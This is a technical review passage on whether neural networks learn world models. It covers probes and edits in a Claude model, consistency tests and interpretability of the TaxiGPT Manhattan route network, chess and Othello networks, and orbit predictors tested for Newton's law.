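The lens is built from effects on output, so it should predict what a model reports. It also reveals unstated steps in reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of two-step factual questions.

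The part of a representation that a model can report is small. The researchers took the model's activations for various concepts and split each into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variation. Swapping in another concept's lens part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

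They then gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | detected | detected |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. The model must have used another representation of the language to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no character count. When the researchers asked the model for the count, it appeared in the lens, and editing it changed the answer.

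A model's failure to report a fact is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't represent the fact. A successful edit on one task also doesn't show that other tasks use the same representation. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could easily miss a map or a board position, which no single word names.

A claim that a language model has a world model should therefore specify which facts the model represents, in what kind of text, and for what task it uses them. The evidence supports many such partial representations, some of which affect the model's output. This fits the suggestion by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that general-purpose systems may have only local world models. None of these experiments shows that a language model uses a single world model to answer every question.

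## Tests of consistent behaviour and the dispute over the Manhattan taxi model

Probes and edits test one fact or task at a time, so a network could pass many such tests and still produce outputs that fit no single map or board. Another approach checks whether the outputs are consistent with one another. For example, if two taxi routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same turns after either route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, measured this consistency and concluded that networks trained on taxi routes were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of those networks and found an accurate map.

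### When two histories lead to the same state

Vafa and colleagues consider domains that are *deterministic finite automata*, such as Othello and street networks. Such a domain has a finite number of states, and in each state every token is either illegal or leads to exactly one next state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that these states can be defined using sequences alone. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and the smallest automaton for the domain has one state for each group of equivalent histories. For any two of its states, at least one continuation is therefore legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long.

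Checking whether a network's next move is legal isn't enough to show that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always rates the seven columns equally has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it is exactly right about every next token, but one that is nearly right may have recovered almost none of it.

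They propose two tests. Both treat the network as accepting a move if it gives the move a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples continuations from the network after one history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other.

The *distinction* test takes a history *s*₁ that leads to state *q*₁ and a history *s*₂ that leads to a different state *q*₂. The *boundary* between the states is the set of continuations that are legal from *q*₁ and become illegal from *q*₂ only at their last move. The network has a boundary of its own, defined in the same way by what it accepts after *s*₁ and *s*₂. The test gives two scores:

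recall = share of the true boundary that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂

precision = share of the network's boundary that is legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂

### A three-state example

Suppose an avenue has three intersections, named A, B and C from south to north, and a taxi starts at A. The move N takes the taxi one intersection north, and the move L takes it round a loop road back to A.

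| State | After N | After L | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | N, L |
| B | C | A | N, L |
| C | illegal | A | L |

A and B allow the same next moves, so a test of single moves can't tell them apart. A test of two-move sequences can, because NN is legal from A, but the second N is illegal when starting from B. NN is the only continuation in the boundary between A and B.

A flawed "permissive" network accepts both moves after every history and always rates L slightly higher. A "counting" network, also flawed, always accepts L but accepts N only until the history contains two Ns, because its count does not reset when L returns the taxi to A. The table tests compression with the histories LLL and NNL, which both end at A, and distinction with LLL and LLN, which end at A and B respectively. Both tests use continuations of up to three moves.

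| Network | Top choice legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | always | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permissive | always | 1 | 0 | no boundary |
| Counting | always | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The permissive network passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike. The counting network fails it because it accepts N after LLL but not after NNL. It correctly separates A from B using NN, but it also separates them using NLN and LNN, which are legal from both. It never accepts an illegal move, so checking only whether its moves were legal would not reveal its errors.

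### The tangled map

Vafa and colleagues built their data from records of taxi rides in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained networks on three kinds of route between the recorded endpoints: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" paths), and random walks. They trained TaxiGPT, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 91 million of the random walks.

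All three networks almost always ranked a legal turn first, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The last two columns below show the results when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each step, with the stated probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated lowest.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
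|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks (TaxiGPT) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

TaxiGPT is much better than the other two. It distinguishes different states almost perfectly and handles detours until they make up most of the ride. Its weakness is compression, where it scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move but 50% when they compared full continuations.

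Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of TaxiGPT's routes. A program traced each route on the real map. Where the route took a turn that doesn't exist, it added a street in that direction, choosing the nearby endpoint that kept the rest of the route valid for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. About a fifth of the routes were invalid, so as a control they changed a random turn in the same share of correct routes. The map drawn from these was much tidier. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the finding to the public as a model giving near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map.

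The control rules out scattered random errors as the explanation for the tangled map, but the network might still have the right map and misplace the taxi on it. The drawing program turns every illegal move into a street, so it would draw a tangled map in that case too.

### Legal moves and likely moves

The distinction and compression tests check whether a network has learned which moves are legal, but training rewards it for predicting which moves are likely. Most legal turns never occur on the shortest path to a given destination. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give those turns almost no probability, so it would miss much of the true boundary. The shortest-path networks therefore have low distinction recall partly because they learned their data well. They still fail badly when forced to take detours, which limits their usefulness for giving directions.

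The same problem affects the comparison of the two OthelloGPT networks. Vafa and colleagues report compression of 0.98, distinction precision of 0.99 and distinction recall of 1.00 for the network trained on random games, and 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 for the one trained on championship games. When they replaced 10% of the network's moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97% of games without an illegal move and the championship network completed 5%. Every legal move is likely in a random game, but not in a game between people. Two histories can also lead to the same board but reveal different things about the players, as Karvonen's skill probe suggests for chess, so a good predictor might rightly expect different moves after each. The championship network's compression score of zero is therefore weaker evidence against a represented board than it looks, although its 5%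 completion rate suggests that it did not learn the rules well.

The tests also work by prompting a model, without access to its probabilities. Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged a further clue to be consistent with one set and not the other, and its compression score was 0.21.

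### Chess games that force an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a weaker requirement. They call a network *sound* if its top-ranked move is legal after every legal history. A sound network may omit most legal moves, as the counting network does. The definition needs no probability threshold, and one counterexample is enough to show that a network isn't sound.

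Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on six collections of chess games, using four training objectives. To find counterexamples, they had a program play White against each network in 1,000 games, starting from openings in the network's training data. The program always plays the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games.

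The table shows how often an opponent forced an error from two networks with ordinary next-token training.

| Training games | Start of the test game | Random opponent | Searching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | familiar opening | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | familiar opening | 11% | just under 40% |
| 16 million human games | 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The network trained on human games looked much safer against the searching opponent, but less so when games began in unfamiliar positions. Human games concentrate probability on a few good moves, so a network trained on them can more easily rank a legal move first in normal positions. Even after 60 random moves, the opponent succeeded less often against this network than against the one trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues' finding that random data gives better results may therefore not hold for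 every test.

These success rates are less surprising given that the random-game network made illegal moves 0.14% of the time in ordinary play, which amounts to an error in about one in eight games of average length (97 moves). An opponent that searches for errors only has to find the positions where the network makes mistakes. Around half of the opponent's successes against this network came from the network predicting the end of the game too early, not from an illegal move of a piece. Some networks with other training objectives failed mainly after move 150, the longest game length in their data, which suggests a problem with sequence length more than with the rules of chess.

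Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board read by a probe has no causal role in most of their networks. A program that chose moves to maximise the probe's errors was a weak opponent, and the changes that would improve the probe's output were almost at right angles to those that would improve the move prediction. But their probes read only the last layer, so these results leave open whether earlier layers use the board. In OthelloGPT, edits to the middle layers worked, while edits to the last layers had almost no effect.

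### The map inside TaxiGPT

Beckmann and colleagues had TaxiGPT's weights, so they could check whether its incoherent output came from an incoherent internal map. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. To locate the taxi on new rides, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the activations. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

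To test whether later layers use this position, they chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction at layer 11 and added the other's. If the network uses the represented position, it should now choose the move that would reach the destination from the other intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and none without an edit. Across all the scenes they could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections.

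A street map must also record which turns are legal and where each street leads. The activation directions for intersections encode the legal turns, since applying the network's output map to them gave exactly the right set for 99.4% of intersections. To find where the streets lead, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection from the current activations. At intersections left out of training, the probes picked the correct next intersection from 4,516 candidates in 89.2% of cases.

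The probes might have supplied part of that answer. The intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe for N could learn to select the intersection a short distance north. The other test avoids this problem. It inserts one intersection's direction and gives the network a turn, so the network has to compute the next intersection itself. For 76.6% of streets, the direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection, and for 93.3% the correct one was among the top five. This is direct evidence that TaxiGPT represents how moves change the state, which the Othello experiments left unclear.

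TaxiGPT also tracks position differently from OthelloGPT, which seems to reconstruct the board from the moves at every turn. TaxiGPT relies instead on its own recent estimates of where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the represented positions from all earlier steps of a ride, they could identify the current position only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. When they kept the last six positions, the figure was 91.7%. Removing the directions for the earlier moves had little effect.

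### The goal compass

Reaching a destination takes more than a map of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the residual stream in which the angle corresponds to the compass bearing from the taxi to its goal. This *goal compass*, as they call it, has a median error of 18.1°.

Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel in roughly that direction, again with a median error of 18.1°. When the compass was removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached goals 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time instead of 94%. Removing a random plane changed almost nothing. So TaxiGPT has separate mechanisms for choosing legal turns and for choosing turns towards the goal, which a single score for "having a world model" would not distinguish.

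### How the network loses its place

If the map is this accurate, the illegal moves must have another cause. Beckmann and colleagues traced them to superposition, the overlap between the directions that represent intersections. The 4,516 directions lie mostly within 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions, and each is on average only 48° from its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength 500. An intersection whose direction is 48° away then registers 500 × cos 48°, or about 335, so other activity would have to make up the difference of 165 for the wrong intersection to score higher. If the true signal falls to 200, the difference is only 66. Background activity along an intersection's direction is typically around 50, and there are thousands of competing directions, so a weak signal makes mistakes much more likely.

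The signal weakens most when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal. This almost never happens in training, where the typical goal is 9 moves from the start. In the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, the typical goal was 32 moves away. On rides like these, TaxiGPT reached the goal for 81% of start and goal pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, so illegal moves explain at most about half of its failures. Of the illegal moves, 57% occurred in states where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go, although only 5.4% of all states were like this.

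Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what was happening in the activations:

- In 25% of cases, the direction for a related but wrong intersection was strongest, and the network chose a turn that is legal there.
- In 24%, the true intersection was still strongest, but wrong ones together favoured an illegal turn.
- In 29%, the true signal was so weak that the strongest direction had almost nothing to do with it.
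- In 16%, the taxi was far from its goal late in the ride, and a signal to stop had appeared along with unusually strong background activity.

Most of the rest were moves that came up by chance even though the network gave them a tiny probability. Clearing the background activity from the position directions cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the category.

The same problem explains much of the detour result. The lowest-rated legal turn nearly always leads away from the goal, so repeated detours produce the long, unfinished rides on which the signal is weak. A single forced turn disturbs the represented position no more than an ordinary turn does.

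Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In all of them, including the 94 that failed, the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is, not just on whether the network represents both routes as ending at the same intersection.

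The test is also strict. A pair passes only if the network accepts every move in 30 sampled continuations. For the most distant destinations, each continuation was about 85 moves long, so the network had to accept about 2,550 moves per pair. If each move had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of rejection, only about 8% of these pairs would pass.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

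| Test | Unchanged | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without illegal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This shows that later layers can use a clear position signal to make legal moves, so weak signals cause many of the failures. But the researchers supplied the true position from outside, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The diagnosis is therefore convincing for illegal moves but less complete for detours and compression.

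### Why intersections with the same turns lie close together

The intersection directions tend to cluster by legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Geography had a weaker effect. The researchers call this arrangement *affordance packing*, where an intersection's "affordance" is its set of legal turns.

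The arrangement limits the damage from mistakes. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next move is still legal, and the positions stored at recent steps can help it recover. When it recovered from a mistake, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same turns as the true one. When a related but wrong intersection led to an illegal move, the legal turns at the two intersections typically overlapped by only a third.

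The order in which a network learns may be a simpler explanation for how the grouping begins. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, the directions gave exactly the right legal turns for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of intersections individually. The network apparently learned which turns were legal before it learned to tell apart intersections that allow the same turns. By the end of training, the researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections, and most of the grouping remained.

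Grouping by legal moves is weak evidence that a network lacks a finer map, because a network early in training and one with a complete map can both show it. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) describes such grouping in a network trained on random walks through small grids. The network's middle layers arranged positions by their coordinates, and its last layers grouped them by which moves were possible. The inductive bias probe, a transfer test, has nonetheless led researchers to view grouping by legal moves more critically.

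### Which networks learn the map

The researchers disagree mostly about TaxiGPT. For the networks trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' conclusions. The table also includes two smaller networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). These networks trained on the same random walks as TaxiGPT, but for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. One of them also learned to predict its next activations from its current ones and the next turn, which in theory pushes a network towards keeping a belief state.

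| Network | Intersections identified reliably | Position edits work in most scenes | Streets recovered | Rides without illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| TaxiGPT | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Smaller, six passes | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| Smaller, six passes, predicts activations | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% |

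The shortest-path networks do have a goal compass, with an error of about 25°. They seem to have learned which way to head without learning most of the streets, but they still contain some information about position. Vafa and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe that identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path network. Judged by probe accuracy alone, this network would have looked almost as good as TaxiGPT. Beckmann and colleagues found that directions from such a probe were better for reading than the averages they used, but worse for editing.

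Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar contrast on 4×4 grids. In a network trained on random walks, erasing the activations for all earlier moves made no difference from layer 8 onwards, so the network had already computed the position by then. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the earlier moves throughout their layers. The networks also differed in which tokens counted towards training, so the choice of routes may not be the only cause.

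### What the two kinds of test can settle

Vafa and colleagues say a network recovers an automaton only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences. TaxiGPT doesn't, so it fails this definition regardless of what researchers find inside it. The tests show that its routes are inconsistent, but they can't establish that its internal map is inconsistent too. Like probes, the tests require researchers to know the true map.

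Beckmann and colleagues can tell a wrong map from a wrong taxi position, but an accurate map doesn't guarantee legal moves. The smaller network trained for six passes does slightly worse than TaxiGPT on street recovery and position edits, yet it makes fewer illegal moves. It loses track of the taxi at 0.56% of steps on difficult rides, compared with 1.52% for TaxiGPT. Its compression score is almost identical to TaxiGPT's (0.523 against 0.524), so the score doesn't reflect this improvement. A network at the start of training scored 0.40 on compression when only 1.8% of its rides were free of illegal moves, because it made the same mistakes after both of the histories that the test compares.

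If TaxiGPT's map were wrong, it would need to learn the streets better, but if it mainly loses track of its position on long rides, it would need more practice on those, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. If their diagnosis is right, training a network on long rides with distant goals should make illegal moves rarer even if its internal street map hardly changes.

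## Transfer tests and the search for Newton's law in orbit predictors

A driver who knows a city's streets needs only a few examples to learn its fare zones. If a trained network contains a model of its domain, it should also quickly learn new tasks that depend on the domain's state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A foundation model is a network trained once and then adapted to many tasks.

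In their main example, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. In the 17th century, Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would appear. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applies to cannonballs and tides.

### The inductive bias probe

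A learning procedure that sees only a few examples has to guess about all other cases, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to make some guesses rather than others. To measure a network's inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues create a task by randomly labelling each state of the domain 0 or 1. They *fine-tune* the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this for 100 tasks, starting from the original network each time. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) had already used inductive bias to evaluate language models.

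If *m*(*x*) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for the input *x*, the two scores are

R-IB = probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to the same state

D-IB = probability that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) when *x* and *x*′ lead to different states

R-IB measures whether the network treats equal states alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states. Neither score measures whether the predictions are correct.

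MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the simplest domain with a frog that moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on pad 1. The histories "stay" and "right, left" both end on pad 1, while "right" ends on pad 2. Suppose the fine-tuning examples give the labels for "stay" and "right". The table shows three learners' predictions for "stay", "right, left" and "right", in that order.

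| Labels of pads 1 and 2 | Tracks the frog | Always predicts 0 | Goes by the first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even the learner that tracks the frog has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labelling gives both pads the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect. Neither score is meaningful alone. The learner that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB, and a learner that tossed a coin for every history would match the ideal raw D-IB of 0.5.

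### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer and four networks that read a sequence step by step while keeping a running memory (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After next-token training, the networks' top choices were always legal with five lily pads, and legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned untrained networks, which start from random weights. Each cell below gives the untrained network's rescaled score, followed by the trained network's.

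| Network | R-IB, five pads | D-IB, five pads | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

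The networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads rose to five. Even with five pads, training on the frog's calls helped in most cases. In Othello, training lowered D-IB for every design. It also made the transformer no better at giving equal boards the same predictions, so by these scores the transformer was worse after 20 million games than with random weights. The untrained RNN had a D-IB of 0.99, but its R-IB of 0.23 means that it also gave different predictions for equal boards, so the high D-IB doesn't indicate a good model.

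The Othello scores cover only openings of up to ten moves. When two randomly chosen games reach the same board, they nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by ignoring the order. To rule this out, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves. The labels are random, though, so even a network that represented every square would have to guess the labels of boards missing from its 100 examples. It might reasonably guess the same label for similar boards, which would lower its D-IB.

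Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the incorrect predictions often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than other pairs, so a general tendency to treat similar boards alike could explain part of this. A network can also group boards this way and still have a finer map, as TaxiGPT's clusters of intersections show.

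A more natural transfer test gave a different result. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge which colour has more discs on the board, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more along the edges. Training the networks on moves first raised accuracy on all three tasks for all five designs. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on the first task and from 86% to 97% on the second. The answers depend on which discs have changed colour, so the network must have reused something it had learned about the board.

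Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. They report only the magnitudes of the correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with *worse* transfer. The untrained RNN accounts for much of this, since its ratio is about 23 and no other network's exceeds 5. Even so, the published figures don't show that the probe predicts useful transfer.

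### Five wrong laws of gravitation

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins with one token per bin. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predicted positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

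The state here consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used weighted sums of these as the made-up tasks. They compared the network's predictions with those of a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then tested force directly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

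*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force, as an arrow with a length and a direction, at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A much simpler method, which looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states, did well.

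To see what law the network's predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*. Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula whose form the researcher has chosen, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the form. The program they used, PySR, combines variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas, and keeps changing the better ones. It has to balance accuracy against simplicity, because a long enough formula can fit almost anything. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, describe a score that divides each formula's gain in accuracy over the next simpler candidate by its added complexity. With invented errors, and complexity counted as the number of symbols, it works like this:

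| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*₁/*r* | 3 | 0.600 | – |
| *m*₁*m*₂/*r* | 5 | 0.400 | 0.200/2 = 0.10 |
| *m*₁*m*₂/(*r* × *r*) | 7 | 0.001 | 0.399/2 = 0.20 |
| *m*₁*m*₂/(*r* × *r*) + 0.01 | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0001/2 = 0.00005 |

The third formula wins. The fourth is slightly more accurate, but the improvement is too small to justify two more symbols.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. When they ran PySR on five random samples of its predictions, they got a different law each time.

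| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five equations don't include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with the lookup method that used the true state, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples.

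All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. More likely, the five formulas differ because no short formula fits that function, so a slightly different sample is enough to change which poor formula scores best.

They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without explaining what those ten numbers represented. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The experiment was small, and newer models have since surpassed all three.

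### Gravitation from a network with Newton's laws built in

Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's formula from a trained network, using real data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used a *graph network*, which represents each of the 31 bodies as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. A small network inside it takes the displacement between two bodies and their masses, and outputs an arrow for the force between them. The predicted acceleration of body *i* is

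*a*ᵢ = (sum of the arrows acting on *i*) / *v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is a number that the network learns for each body.

This design builds in two of Newton's laws of motion. Dividing by *v*ᵢ gives *v*ᵢ the role of mass in the second law, *F* = *ma*. The third law says that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, so Lemos and colleagues computed one arrow per pair and reversed it for the other body. They also rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space was special. The network still had to learn how force depends on distance and mass.

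After training the full network on 30 years of orbits, the researchers ran PySR on the small network that computes the arrows. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score had the form of Newton's law. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, which drifted off course after several months. The formula therefore describes the solar system more accurately than it describes the network.

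Lemos and colleagues say that the built-in laws were essential to this result. They also knew where to look because their design, unlike the transformer's, assigned force to one component.

Some masses remained hard to recover, which affects how to interpret the transformer's failure. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, *a* = *F*/*m*₁ = *Gm*₂/*r*², so if the planet barely moves the bodies around it, their orbits carry almost no information about its mass. In the main simulations by Vafa and colleagues, planets didn't affect one another and the star's motion was negligible. The transformer therefore couldn't have inferred *m*₁ from the positions, although it needed *m*₁ to predict the size of the force. The lookup method received *m*₁ as part of the true state, so the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers reduced the problem by including two true forces from each test system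 in the fine-tuning data.

Unknown masses can't explain all the failures. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest force on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals both masses. From that network's force predictions, PySR extracted another wrong formula, *m*₁/e^*r*.

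### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the failure and repair it with weaker assumptions than the graph network's. They first attributed the failure to the coordinate tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant bins. In the released orbit network, a linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute 1/*r*² if it can't measure distance.

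In smaller experiments on a point moving back and forth, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise predictions.

These probes read only the vectors at the network's input. Later layers may build a better map, and a network that predicts positions so accurately must encode them precisely in some form. The poor input map plausibly made distances harder to compute, but it doesn't prove that the network couldn't compute them.

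Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with the coordinates themselves, as both input and output. Small errors now built up when a network predicted many steps from its own earlier predictions, sometimes sending the planet into the Sun. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the networks more robust to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, they predicted orbits better than the best token-based networks.

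The last change was to the *context length*, the number of past positions a network can see. If Δ*t* is a short time step and *M* is the star's mass, Newton's laws give approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − Δ*t*² *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the star. This formula needs only two past positions. With 100 positions, a network could instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The table shows how well linear probes could read the forces and the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

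| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer contexts steadily favoured the ellipse. Networks with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. The researchers therefore got networks to compute Newtonian forces by withholding context that would have improved their predictions.

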